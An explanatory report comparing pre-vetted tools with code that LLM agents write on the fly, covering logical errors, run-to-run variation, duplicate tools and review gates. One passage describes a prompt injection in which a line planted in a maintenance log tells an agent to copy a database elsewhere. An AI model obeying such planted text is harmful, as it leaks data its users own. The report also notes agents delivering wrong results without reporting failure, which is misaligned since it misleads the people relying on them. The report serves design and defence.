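# Pre-vetted tools and on-the-fly code generation in LLM agents

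## How does a pre-vetted tool differ from code an agent writes on the fly?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text, which can include computer code or instructions to other programs. An LLM agent is a system that gives an LLM a task and ways to act on it, such as querying a database, editing a file, sending a message or stopping a machine. In the survey *Generative to Agentic AI*, Schneider (2025) distinguishes agents from earlier chatbots mainly by their multi-step reasoning and their use of tools to interact with an environment.

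Developers have two basic ways to let an agent act. They can give it functions that someone wrote, tested and approved before the agent was deployed, or they can let it write and run new code for each request. Many working systems use both.

### The agent loop

Both designs run on the same cycle, which *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) breaks into turns. In each turn, the model receives an observation, which is either a message from the user or the result of its previous action. The model may plan in words before it outputs an action. The software around the model then carries out the action and returns the result as the next observation. The cycle stops when the model gives an answer instead of another action, or when it reaches a turn limit.

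The model only outputs text and never accesses the database directly, so much depends on what kind of text the surrounding software accepts as an action.

An agent can act by calling a tool, which here means a function with a name, a description, and defined inputs and outputs. The model receives descriptions of the tools in its tool library (the stored set available to it) and outputs a tool's name and input values, usually in a structured text format called JSON. The software then runs the function, and the model does not need access to its code. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to external tools and data, which makes it easier for models from different developers to use the same tools.

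In the other kind of action, called on-the-fly code generation, the agent writes new code, most often in Python, and runs it while handling a request. The software passes the code to an interpreter and returns whatever the program prints, or the error message if it crashes. A single program can loop over a hundred machines and feed the output of one function into another, whereas an agent limited to JSON calls would have to act once per machine.

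### One request through both designs

Suppose a factory manager asks an agent, "Which machines exceeded their error threshold yesterday?"

With on-the-fly generation, no code specific to this question exists when it arrives. The model has a Python interpreter and access to a metrics database. It first writes a few lines of code to list the tables, and finds one with hourly error counts and another with thresholds. It then writes a longer program that fetches yesterday's counts, matches each machine to its threshold and prints the machines above it. The program might crash because the model guessed a column name wrong. The model then uses the error message to correct the name, and the second run prints four machines, which the model reports to the manager.

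In writing that program, the agent made several choices that nobody had asked the manager about. "Yesterday" could mean midnight to midnight in the factory's time zone or in the database's. A machine could count as over its threshold after one bad hour, or only if its daily average was too high. The program also had to handle machines with missing readings in some way. A misspelt column name would stop the program with an error, but a poor choice on any of these points would not. Unless the builders added a check, nobody reads the code, and the manager sees only four machine names. The program is then discarded, except perhaps for a copy in a log. If the manager asks the same question tomorrow, the agent writes a new program, which may make different choices. This is part of why *ToolSmith* (Vakudavathu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) calls such code "ephemeral and not validated".

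With a pre-vetted toolset, most of the work happened weeks before the manager asked. Somebody noticed that managers ask this question and wrote a specification, a statement of what the tool should do: use factory time, count by the hour, include only values strictly above the threshold, and put missing readings in a separate list. A developer, or an LLM, wrote a function to match it, say `machines_over_threshold`, which takes a site and a date. Automated tests ran the function on days for which the developers knew the right answer, a reviewer read and approved the code, and the function went into the library under a version number. When the manager's question arrives, the model picks this tool from the descriptions and fills in the site and the date. It can still pick the wrong tool or the wrong date, but it cannot change the meaning of "exceeded" through this tool. The function remains in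 the library, and the same inputs on the same data give the same list.

Pre-vetted tools are limiting when a user asks a question they were not built to answer. If the manager asks which machines came within five per cent of their threshold, and nobody wrote a function for that, the agent must decline, stretch an unsuitable tool or write code after all. OpenAI's *Build Your Own Code Interpreter*, a guide for developers from early 2025, makes the same point using traffic-accident data. With predefined functions alone, a developer would have to write one for every question a user might ask, from the main causes of accidents to the best level of fines. If the agent generates the code, the developer does not need to foresee each question.

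In the guide, the agent that writes code works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials running code can reach. This sandbox is a container with no network connection and no access to the host computer's files. A second agent copies the data into the container, and because it can read the host's files, the guide restricts it to predefined tools. This small application therefore uses both designs, chosen according to how much each agent can access.

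*Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case close to the manager's question, at an Amazon fulfilment centre. An agent there diagnoses alarms by following a written procedure with 44 decision points, some of which test whether a metric has crossed an alert threshold. In the earlier version, a subordinate agent took 10 to 20 model turns at each decision point to write fresh code and query the metrics through MCP. The newer version makes one tool call per point. The written procedure didn't specify field names, how to treat missing values or what to do when a metric exactly equals the threshold, much the same gaps as in the factory example. An LLM wrote the tools before deployment and filled these gaps using recorded runs against the live data and test cases with known answers, which were based on logic that subject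 experts had specified. The agent still writes code when a tool is missing or fails.

### Four choices that often get confused

The difference between a pre-vetted tool and code an agent writes on the fly involves at least four decisions, which a designer can make separately.

Approved tools do not have to be written by hand, and those in the Amazon system were not. *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about digital models of buildings, compares functions that experts wrote by hand with functions that a pipeline of seven specialised LLM agents produced for the same kind of work.

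People or models can make a tool at build time, before deployment, or an agent can make one at run time, while it handles requests. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes a software-engineering agent that makes its own tools in the middle of a task, such as one for editing files and another for printing publication records from an unusual file format that the task involved. These are tools, but nobody vetted them before use. When code is written also affects who can influence it. By the time an agent writes code at run time, it may have read outside data, which may contain a prompt injection, text written to make an agent follow someone else's instructions. For example, a line planted in a machine's maintenance log could tell the agent to copy the whole database elsewhere. That line could influence a program the agent writes afterwards. It could also affect which pre-vetted functions the agent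 calls and with what inputs, but it cannot change the code of a function that a reviewer has already approved.

Systems vary most in what checks the code, which can be automated tests, another model, a person, several of these in sequence, or nothing at all. *El Agente Forjador* (2026), a system for quantum simulation, has one agent write a tool with unit tests (small tests of individual functions) and revise the tool until every test passes. A separate reviewer agent then checks that the tool is correct and has a proper interface. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tries each generated tool on up to 16 questions set aside for testing and has an LLM judge score the tool's quality. A review gate is any check that code must pass before it enters the library or runs, and a check's detection rate is the share of faulty items it catches.

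A permission prompt asks a person to approve one action just before the agent takes it. This is different from a code review, because a person can click "allow" when an agent asks to run a script without having read the script.

The final difference is how long the code is kept. It can be discarded after the request, kept for a session or saved permanently in a library. A fault in a saved function will recur in every later request that uses it, but the function is also fixed, so people can inspect it, test it again and withdraw it. Kujanpää's team also found that, because each tool returned the same output for the same input, its logs exposed inconsistencies in the input data that run-to-run variation in freshly generated code had hidden.

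Supervised tool creation is one combination of these choices. The function is written at build time, possibly entirely by an LLM. A person then reviews it, and the approved version stays in the library. "Supervised" here means that a person oversees the writing, not that a model is trained on examples paired with correct answers, which is supervised learning. The two are easy to confuse because both occur around tools. Schneider observes that models often learn tool use "in a supervised manner", from problem descriptions matched with the right function calls. The Amazon project by Kujanpää and colleagues involves both. They trained a small model on a larger model's successful runs, which is supervised learning. Separately, they require manual review before a corrected version of a tool goes live, which is supervision of tool creation.

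### Where the two designs came from

The first tool-using language models called search engines and similar services from a fixed set that people had chosen, as *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* describes. In May 2023, three research groups had the models write the tools instead.

In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (LATM), Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) divided the work between two models. A strong, expensive model, the tool maker, was given three solved examples of a task and wrote a general Python function for it, then wrote unit tests from three more examples. A cheaper model, the tool user, handled all later instances by calling the function. With GPT-4 as maker and GPT-3.5 as user, the pair performed about as well as GPT-4 in both roles, at much lower cost. This is the clearest precedent for separating build time from run time, but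 its purpose was to save money. No person reviewed the functions, and the automatic check was limited. When a test failed, the tool maker corrected only how the test called the function, not the function itself, and repeated failure ended the attempt.

In *CREATOR* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2023), the model first wrote a general tool for each problem, such as a solver for three simultaneous equations, and then separately decided how to apply it to the numbers in the question. The aim was to separate abstract reasoning from detail. An interpreter ran the code, and if it crashed, the model used the error message to repair it. On a set of competition mathematics problems, ChatGPT scored 59.7% with this method, against 53.9% for the best baseline, which wrote an ordinary program for each problem. The researchers corrected some code by hand, but only in the worked examples in the prompt, and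 nobody reviewed the tools the model then wrote.

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that played the video game Minecraft by writing short programs, for tasks such as crafting a stone shovel or fighting zombies, and stored the ones that worked in a growing library. For each new task, it retrieved the five most relevant programs and built on them. A second instance of GPT-4 judged from the state of the game whether a program had achieved its task, and no person reviewed the code. Voyager called its stored programs "skills", but the term has since broadened. It now usually means a reusable package of instructions for an agent, sometimes with scripts attached, so a skill may contain code without being a tool.

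CodeAct, from the 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues that set out the agent loop, made code the standard format for actions. Every action on the environment was a piece of Python, and the loop had no step for a person to read the code before it ran. The team compared 17 models on 82 tasks that needed several tools, and 12 of the models did best when they acted in code. The strongest, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks in code, 53.7% with plain-text calls and 52.4% with JSON. These models are now old, and the generated programs called tools that the researchers had written by hand. The experiment therefore supports using code to combine tools, but has little bearing on whether a model's own functions are better than curated ones.

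*DynaSaur* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2024) combines the two lines of work, code as action and a library that grows. It argues that a fixed set of actions restricts what an agent can plan and takes people a great deal of effort to list and implement. Its agent writes functions at run time and keeps the ones that execute so it can reuse them in later tasks. But a function that computes the wrong average can still execute, and no person reviews what enters the library.

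## What logical errors arise when an agent writes new code for each request?

A logical error is a fault in code that runs to the end but returns a wrong answer. If a program for the factory manager reads the wrong day's error counts, it still finishes normally and prints a list of machines. A crash is easier to notice because, as Adnan and Kuhn (2026) explain in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, it happens when code breaks a rule that the interpreter enforces, such as the rule against reading the eleventh item of a ten-item list. A function that picks out odd numbers when the task was to pick out even ones breaks no rule of the language, so someone has to know what the task required to see that the answer is wrong.

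Agents also miss normal-looking wrong values more often than error messages. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tampered with the tools of six models over 1,920 trials. The agents treated explicit errors as a problem 91.3% of the time, compared with 58.8% for values of the right type but with the wrong content, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 per cent. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where nothing was wrong, so some of that 58.8% may be luck. The wrong values came from tools rather than the agents' own programs, but an agent that runs its own code has to judge normal-looking results in the same way.

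### The main kinds

The program can read the wrong field or metric, one that resembles what the user asked for. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) describes a program that searched book records for a publication year and picked up part of an ISBN instead. Kujanpää and colleagues found that freshly written code in Amazon's alarm system sometimes used a similar metric in place of the one in the procedure.

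A program has a **wrong boundary condition** when it treats a value exactly on a limit as if it were on the wrong side. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in SQL, the standard database query language. The query should count patients with an abnormal level of fibrinogen, a blood protein, where normal is defined as between 150 and 450.

```sql
-- Wrong: counts a patient at exactly 150 or 450 as abnormal
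WHERE FG <= 150 OR FG >= 450

-- Right
WHERE FG < 150 OR FG > 450
```

The wrong version was a reference answer in BIRD, a widely used set of database questions. Liu and colleagues found that 106 of the BIRD reference answers they examined (6.91%) were faulty, so errors of this kind also occur in answers that people prepared as a standard of correctness.

**Wrong unit or format.** One data source in the Amazon system switched without notice from percentages (75) to decimals (0.75). Code that compares 0.75 with a threshold of 50 runs without an error message but never detects a problem. Date formats cause similar errors. If a database stores dates as text in the form 2023-01-01 and a query selects dates later than "01/01/23", the database compares the text character by character and returns every date since the year 1000.

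**Generated code can mishandle missing values.** Suppose a machine has four hourly readings, two of them missing, and its threshold is an average of five errors an hour.

```python
readings = [3, None, None, 9]

# Treats a missing reading as zero errors: average 3.0, below the threshold
sum(r or 0 for r in readings) / len(readings)

# Leaves missing readings out: average 6.0, above the threshold
known = [r for r in readings if r is not None]
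sum(known) / len(known)
```

The second version is usually better, but the first is right if the sensor sends nothing when there are no errors. The code alone does not show whether the sensor works this way.

**Wrong aggregation** occurs when the program adds where it should average, groups data incorrectly or counts items twice. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026) reports that models often add together the "male", "female" and "total" rows in population tables, which counts everyone twice. Programs can also join tables incorrectly. In one case from *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side. It joined them without specifying which rows belonged together, producing a tidy table of 25 rows, one for every possible pairing.

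### How often generated code contains them

Logical errors are harder to count than crashes. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) classifies 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed. It leaves out programs with wrong outputs because judging those requires reasoning about what each program should do. To count logical errors, researchers need questions with known answers.

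Yan and colleagues examined the failures of DS-STAR, an agent that writes code for each question and repeatedly checks its own work, on 1,054 data-analysis tasks from three benchmarks. Running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent scored zero on 580 tasks. In 405 of those (38% of all tasks), it delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no failure. It delivered nothing on only 84 tasks. The researchers gave each silent error one main category. Among tasks with a delivered answer, 17.6% had the wrong scope or selection of data and 12.4% had a wrong transformation of it. The remaining categories were wrong calculations, wrong outputs, and fabricated or unsupported data.

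Benchmark questions are often chosen to be hard, so the 38% is a poor guide to routine work. In the Amazon system, where requests repeat and follow a written procedure, the code-writing agents were wrong on less than 3% of alarms.

Liu and colleagues studied single database queries that three systems had generated from English questions. They compared the results with cleaned reference answers and had two doctoral students sort 999 faulty queries into nine categories and 31 subcategories. Wrong, missing or extra columns and tables were the most common faults, and wrong conditions and values were also frequent. Of the 667 errors they checked from one system, CodeS, on the BIRD benchmark, 658 were logical errors and only nine were faults that the database would report.

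CodeS is an older system, and more recent agents seem better at finding the right data. *DataSpace* (2026) traced 136 failures by Grok 4.5 and attributed only three to choosing the wrong source. In 71 cases, the agent made the mistake while assembling the requested output, often with the wrong columns. In *Data Analysis in the Wild*, 4.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors came from using the wrong table, and 32.4% came from omitting a filter that the question only implied. The studies define their categories differently, so this could partly be an effect of labelling. A missing implied filter is hard for a user to spot because the program does everything the question explicitly asked.

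A faulty program can also return the right answer by luck. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write queries for 100 BIRD questions. Of the queries, 84 ran and 20 gave the reference answer. But 11 of those 20 failed an automatic check for problems such as a wrong filter or grouping. The check compared each query with a reference version and may have rejected some valid alternatives. The queries that were actually faulty could give wrong answers if the data changed.

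### Why the same request can get different answers

A language model chooses each piece of text from a range of likely continuations, so it can write a different program each time it receives the same request. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Setting it to zero reduces the variation, but *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) points out that this still doesn't guarantee identical output, because of the way graphics processors run calculations in parallel.

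*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models at four temperatures on one data-analysis task. Outputs differed even between runs with identical settings, and two agents could reach different conclusions from the same data. The factory manager's list of machines could also change between two runs on the same day's data.

According to *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026), results vary little between runs when the prompt gives explicit, single-step instructions, but when the model must infer unstated technical context, the same prompt can succeed in one run and fail silently in another. Repeating a task does not always expose the problem. In the paper's simulation of moving lithium ions, all five runs of a basic configuration contained silent errors.

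### How small error rates add up

A request often takes several steps, and one wrong step can spoil the answer. Suppose a request has seven steps and freshly written code gets each one wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all seven are right is 0.99 multiplied by itself seven times, so the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.99^7 ≈ 1 − 0.932 = 0.068, or about 6.8%.

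With 20 steps it would be about 18%. The calculation assumes that errors in different steps are independent, which may not be true. If a model misreads "yesterday", it may do so in every step that uses the date, which concentrates the errors in fewer requests. With seven steps at 1% each, the share of requests containing an error is between 1%, if the errors always occur together, and 7%, if they never do. Some errors will not affect the final answer.

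### Scattered errors and repeated errors

A fixed tool, by contrast, repeats any fault it has every time the same case comes up.

If an agent writes new code for the same step in 1,000 requests, and that code is wrong 1% of the time, about ten requests will go wrong, usually between four and sixteen. If the agent uses a vetted tool for that step instead, and there is a 1% chance that reviewers missed a fault affecting every call, there is a 99% chance that no requests go wrong and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is ten wrong requests in both cases. Good vetting should also bring the tool's 1% down, but the pattern of errors changes even if it doesn't.

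Most faults that survive testing are narrower than this. When the least reliable Amazon tools failed their tests, each missed the same one to three unusual cases out of roughly 200, such as a negative denominator. Such a fault can go unnoticed for a long time, but once somebody finds it, a developer can reproduce it, correct the line and add a test. If the system logs its tool calls, the developer can also work out which earlier answers were wrong. If the agent discards its code after each request, the developer needs a log of the program itself, because asking the agent again may produce a correct program and hide the fault.

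Writing new code for each request can help expose errors, however. If an agent answers the same question twice with separately written programs and the answers disagree, at least one is wrong, whereas a faulty tool run twice gives the same wrong answer. If errors were independent and occurred in 6.8% of requests, both programs would contain an error only about 0.5% of the time. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* accordingly recommends running an analysis many times, with models from at least two providers.

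Comparing runs works less well when a model keeps making the same mistake. Adnan and Kuhn took 214 programming tasks that the largest of their four Qwen2.5 models had failed to solve in six attempts, and gave it six fresh attempts at each. A single fresh attempt solved 6.9% of the tasks. If every task had been equally likely to be solved on each attempt, six attempts would have solved about 35% of them, but they solved only 15.9%. Some tasks were evidently much harder for the model than others, and on those it tended to write the same wrong program again. Errors in newly written code are therefore a mixture of one-off slips and repeated misunderstandings, and comparing runs mainly catches the slips.

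A fixed tool does not make the whole agent consistent, because the model still chooses what to call and with what inputs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared repeated runs of six models across 1,140 traces. Agents were fairly consistent in which tools they chose and in what order, scoring 0.87 on average, but less consistent in the inputs they supplied, scoring 0.69.

### What self-repair can and cannot fix

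Self-repair, in which a model uses an error message to correct its own code, works well for many crashes. Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, gave four models up to ten attempts at 32 difficult programming problems. They counted an error as fixed if the next attempt passed more test cases. In Python, the models fixed 24 of 29 crashes but only 192 of 572 wrong answers. In Java, however, they fixed only 4 of 17 crashes. The two models trained to reason at length before answering fixed over half of their wrong answers, about twice the rate of the other two, so stronger models may narrow the gap between crashes and wrong answers.

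After each wrong answer, those models received the test case, the expected output and their actual output. A deployed agent usually lacks this help, because nobody has the expected output when a manager asks a new question.

Adnan and Kuhn measure the difficulty of locating an error in bits. One bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Finding one faulty line among 32 equally likely ones takes five bits, and a pass-or-fail test result provides at most one. Without a test, the agent learns only that the program finished, which does not distinguish a right answer from a plausible wrong one.

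The agent can still look for signs of error, such as a negative count or a total smaller than one of its parts, but telling it to do so may not help. Kraishan prompted two Claude models to check every tool result, and they got no better at detecting wrong values. Another model can act as judge, but it will also make mistakes. Liu and colleagues asked six models whether database queries matched their questions, and the models were right 75% of the time on average. GPT-4o caught 85% of the faulty queries but also rejected almost a third of the correct ones.

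More specific checks have done better. Yan and colleagues built a system called RADAR, in which an agent still writes new queries but software checks them against recorded information about the data. For example, it rejects a join with no pairing condition, or a filter for "United States" in a column that contains only "USA" and "Canada". On the 1,054 tasks, RADAR made 289 silent errors, compared with 405 for DS-STAR. RADAR made 377 with the checks and their feedback switched off. Checks like these turn some logical errors into error messages, which self-repair can then use. They cannot catch a query that is consistent with the data but answers a slightly different question.

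### When the specification is ambiguous

Some wrong answers come from the request rather than the code. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) distinguishes programs that implement a specification incorrectly from specifications that lead the model to something the developer did not intend. Repairing the code fixes only the first problem. Dutta and Moharir give the example of a question about "last quarter", which could mean the calendar quarter or the company's financial quarter. A query written for either meaning would run and be correct for that meaning.

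Freshly written code may interpret an ambiguous term such as "last quarter" differently from one request to the next, while a pre-vetted tool applies the same interpretation for everyone. If that interpretation is wrong, testing may not reveal it, because a developer who takes "last quarter" to mean the calendar quarter will probably write tests that expect the same. Tests with independently chosen answers can expose the difference in interpretation, but an automatic repair process may then fit the code to the examples instead of the rule. This happened with one Amazon tool whose written procedure left an averaging period unclear, and the remedy was to clarify the procedure.

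In both designs, someone who knows the intended meaning has to supply it. A tool's builders can ask once and record the answer in the specification, where a reviewer can challenge it. An agent that writes code can ask the person making the request, who may want the financial quarter today and the calendar quarter tomorrow. It can also state its assumptions alongside the answer. In a related approach, Dutta and Moharir had the model write out its intended filters, joins and calculations before the query. Correct answers rose from 20 to 24 out of 100, too small a difference to show that the method works. The model still had to choose a meaning by itself, and a written plan helps with an ambiguous question only if someone who knows the intended meaning reads it.

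## Why do agents that save their own tools accumulate duplicates?

Saving a tool keeps the meaning of "error rate" the same across requests only if the library has just one tool that calculates it, and agents that write and save their own tools tend to end up with several.

Suppose the factory's agent can add functions to its library. On Monday a manager asks for the error rate of one press, and the agent writes and saves a function to calculate it. On Thursday another manager asks which machine on the packing line had the worst error rate. The agent handles this in a new session with no memory of Monday, so it will reuse the first function only if it searches the library, finds the function and sees that it fits. Otherwise it writes and saves a second function for the same calculation.

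Unless something interrupts this process, the library grows with the number of tasks. *ToolLibGen* (2025), by researchers at Salesforce, used an LLM to extract reusable functions from worked answers to exam-style questions. This produced 175,000 tools from 103,000 mathematics questions, and many of the tools overlapped.

### Where reuse breaks down

The most detailed measurements come from coding agents that extend ordinary software, where the existing functions serve as a tool library. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, gave four models 75 chains of five programming tasks. Every task began in a new session, but the code from earlier tasks stayed in the project, and the instructions listed the functions the agent had already written. A reference solution showed which existing functions were worth calling.

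Agents duplicated code partly because they read fewer of the relevant functions that came with the project, 83.6% in the first task but only 35.4% in the fifth. They also rewrote code they had just read. They opened nearly all of their own earlier functions in every task, yet the share they called fell from 83.9% in the second task to 69.1% in the fifth. By the fifth task, 50.8% of the chains contained at least one function that repeated the logic of an existing one, up from 13.8% after the first. The share of tests passed barely changed, so a developer would not have noticed the duplication from the test results.

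Models differed a good deal. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash left duplicates in 25% to 33% of its chains, and the other three in 51% to 69%.

Ma and colleagues also varied the information about earlier work in the instructions, using one of the weaker models, Qwen3.7-plus. With no information, the agent reused 30.0% of its own functions. A short list of the functions' names, inputs and behaviour raised this to 67.8%, while the complete source code left it at 29.2%. The list came with encouragement to reuse the functions and the source code did not, so the format may not explain the whole increase. A tool library provides a similar list, which should also increase reuse. Even with the list, 69% of this model's chains contained a duplicate by the fifth task.

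### What duplicates cost

Here are the two functions the factory agent might have saved.

```python
def get_error_rate(machine, date):
    """Error rate of a machine on a given date."""
    runs = load_runs(machine, date)
    return 100 * sum(r.errors for r in runs) / sum(r.parts for r in runs)

def machine_error_rate(machine_id, day):
    """Return the error rate for one machine on one day."""
    runs = load_runs(machine_id, day)
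    return sum(r.errors for r in runs) / sum(r.parts for r in runs)
```

For a machine with 3 errors in 200 parts, the first function returns 1.5, a percentage, and the second returns 0.015, a fraction. Each is correct in its own unit and would pass tests written for it. Their descriptions mean the same thing and don't mention the unit. If the alarm threshold is written as a percentage, 1, and the agent picks the second function, it compares 0.015 with 1 and fails to raise the alarm. If the threshold is written as a fraction, 0.01, and the agent picks the first function, a healthy machine with one error in 2,000 parts sets off the alarm, because the function returns 0.05, which is greater than 0.01.

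Now suppose both functions wrongly include the test runs that technicians make after maintenance. A developer traces a suspicious figure to `get_error_rate` and corrects it, but the other function still has the error. The main advantage of a fixed tool over fresh code was that one correction repaired every later answer, and the duplicate removes that advantage. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri et al., 2026) cites earlier research that identified inconsistent updates to copied code as a primary source of software defects.

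Duplicates also make it harder to choose the right tool, even when neither copy is faulty. In a large library, the agent usually sees only a shortlist from a search system, which represents the request and each tool description as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and selects the tools whose numbers are closest to the request's. Near-copies have almost the same numbers, so they take up places on the shortlist together. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), which tested agents on scientific problems, found that expanding a library from 100 to 500 tools did not reliably improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. It attributes this to similar tools, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different input assumptions, which push the right tool off the shortlist or confuse the model when both appear.

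Other experiments support part of this explanation. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 87.1% of the time when it always saw five tools, and 93.1% of the time when the list varied in length and was generally shorter. The difference was larger when the right tool was on the list but not at the top, with rates of 60.9% and 76.8%. The experiment varied the number of tools shown but didn't vary how similar they were.

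*ToolSearcher* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the effect of similarity between tools. Its library held 16,000 tools, and the best model tested chose exactly the right set for 38.8% of requests. Restricting each search to a single category of related tools lowered the F1 score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 0.408 to 0.265. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed tools and wrong extras.) But the searches also found fewer of the right tools, 34.4% instead of 51.6%, so the drop overstates the effect of choosing among similar tools.

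Every tool definition also adds to the text the model has to process. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites guidance from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which 58 tool definitions used about 55,000 tokens (word fragments) before the agent had read a request. At that rate, ten redundant tools would add about 9,500 tokens. Loading definitions only when needed saves most of these tokens, but the agent still has to tell similar tools apart.

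### Checking the library before adding to it

The simplest remedy is to make the agent search the library before it writes a new tool. In *El Agente Forjador*, the quantum-simulation system, an agent starts each task by surveying the library and reading the tools' source code as well as their descriptions. It divides the task into stages, assigns existing tools to the stages they fit, and writes specifications only for what is missing. An LLM check then rejects proposals for single-use scripts. In the factory, such a check should reject a function that only handles press 4 on Monday and accept one that takes any machine and date.

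The system also sorts tools into folders by topic and subdivides any folder with more than ten tools, so later searches can skip irrelevant branches. The researchers report that, over enough tasks, it still produced tools with similar or identical functions.

*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system that writes guardrail tools, which are small programs that check whether another agent's planned actions are dangerous. After EVOLVE drafts a tool, an LLM compares the draft's logic with that of the library's tools for the same category of risk. If one matches, the LLM combines the two. Otherwise, the draft becomes a separate candidate. Both combined tools and new candidates must pass an audit before they enter the library.

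In a run of 252 test cases, the share of tool uses that relied on an existing tool rose from 55.8% to 81.9%, yet the library still grew from 21 tools to 84. Some of that growth reflects new kinds of risk, but the published rule for updating the library adds the combined tool without removing the older one, which could leave near-copies. GPT-4o judged 62.7% of cases correctly without tools and 78.2% with the finished library. The step that matches and combines tools contributed less. F1 fell only from 0.91 to 0.89 when Yang and colleagues removed it in a separate test. The library may be too small for duplicates to do much harm.

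### Merging and removing tools

A library that already contains duplicates needs a clean-up, and comparing every pair soon becomes impractical. The 175,000 mathematics tools form about 15 billion pairs. *ToolLibGen* therefore groups the tools first:

1. An LLM reads a sample of 1,000 tools and proposes a tree of topics, up to four levels deep. It revises the tree as it reads more tools, then assigns each tool to a topic.
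2. Within each topic, a coding agent plans which tools to combine and writes more general versions. Tools for finding a polynomial's roots and its slope at a point might become parts of one polynomial analyser.
3. A reviewing agent has another model answer the original questions with the merged tools. If something has gone missing, the reviewing agent sends the code back with comments, for up to three rounds.

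Merging reduced the 175,000 mathematics tools to 8,900, a science library from 48,000 to 3,100 and a medical one from 142,000 to 5,800. As the number of source questions rose from 1,000 to 20,000, searches of the unmerged mathematics collection found the right tool much less often, while searches of the merged library stayed accurate. Fewer, broader tools are easier to find, so this comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of merging.

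The effect on answers is better evidence. On new questions from a separate benchmark, GPT-4.1 scored 57.1% with no tools and 57.2% with the unmerged collection, so the unmerged tools made almost no difference. Grouping the tools without merging them raised the score to 58.7%, and merging them raised it to 60.6%. The gain from merging was larger on the science questions the tools had been made from, where the score rose from 64.7% to 75.9%.

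A merge can also introduce errors. The reviewing agent tests merged tools on the original questions, so it could miss the loss of a behaviour that none of those questions exercises. The risk is greater if the system never reads the code. *Yunjue Agent Tech Report* (2026) describes a prompt that has an LLM judge from two tools' names and descriptions whether one Python function could cover both. The two error-rate functions count as the same tool by that test. If the merged version returns a percentage, any script that expected a fraction receives a number 100 times too large. Whoever merges the functions has to state the unit in the description and update everything that called the old versions.

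*El Agente Forjador* includes a more careful merger, which reduced 18 tools to 15 in a demonstration. Two of the tools calculated the shape of a molecule, one with a surrounding solvent and one without, and used different names, `energy` and `final_energy`, for the same result. The merger combined them into one tool with an optional solvent and consistent names. A separate agent checked the merged tools, and the originals stayed in a backup folder. The researchers switched merging off in their main benchmark because the libraries there were small, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

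According to *ToolLibGen*, TroVE, a 2024 method by Wang, Fried and Neubig, alternated between adding tools to a toolbox and removing unused ones. *MetaForge* (2026) also checks for duplicates. A judge model groups overlapping new tools and keeps the most complete and general one in each group, and the system then uses a running count of calls to decide which tools to retain. When agents in *El Agente Forjador* made tools from scratch for each task, they never called 6% to 19% of them, depending on the model. Call counts are a crude guide, however, because an essential tool, such as one for an annual stocktake, may be used only once a year.

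### Whether a reviewer would notice

In supervised tool creation, a person reviews each new function before it enters the library, but duplicates can still get through. A reviewer who receives `machine_error_rate` by itself sees a short, correct function with a sensible name, and nothing in it shows that `get_error_rate` already exists. The reviewer has to remember the other function or search for it, and memory is unreliable when the library has hundreds of tools.

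Huang and colleagues measured how closely new functions in pull requests (proposed code changes that developers review before accepting) resembled functions already in one busy open-source project. Each request's highest similarity score averaged 0.287 for AI agents and 0.153 for people. Across a wider set of 3,858 pull requests, reviewers' comments on the agents' work nevertheless expressed less anger and disgust than comments on human work. The researchers suspect that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant. That is possible, but reviewers can point out duplicates politely, and the study measured the tone of their comments rather than whether they spotted the duplicates.

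A review gate can make up for this by running the search itself and showing the reviewer the closest existing tools next to the new one. The reviewer then has to decide why both are needed rather than whether the new function is correct, and a person who knows the factory can do that. The search should compare what the code does as well as its wording, since agents often rewrite existing logic with different names and structure.

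### Discarding the code instead

An agent that discards its code after each request has no library to clean up. It repeats work, but it can still cost less to run than an agent that saves its tools. On the chemistry tasks in *El Agente Forjador*, agents that solved each task directly in code cost an average of $1.24 per task. Agents that reused a ready-made library cost $1.83, not counting the cost of building it, and agents that made new tools for every task cost $3.62.

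The benefit of reusing the library was higher quality, with an average score of 85.8% compared with 76.7% for direct coding. On a second set of tasks, in quantum dynamics, reuse scored only slightly higher, at 93.2% compared with 91.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 had built the library while working through the same tasks, so an agent facing unfamiliar ones would probably gain less from it.

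## What security weaknesses do agent-written tools introduce?

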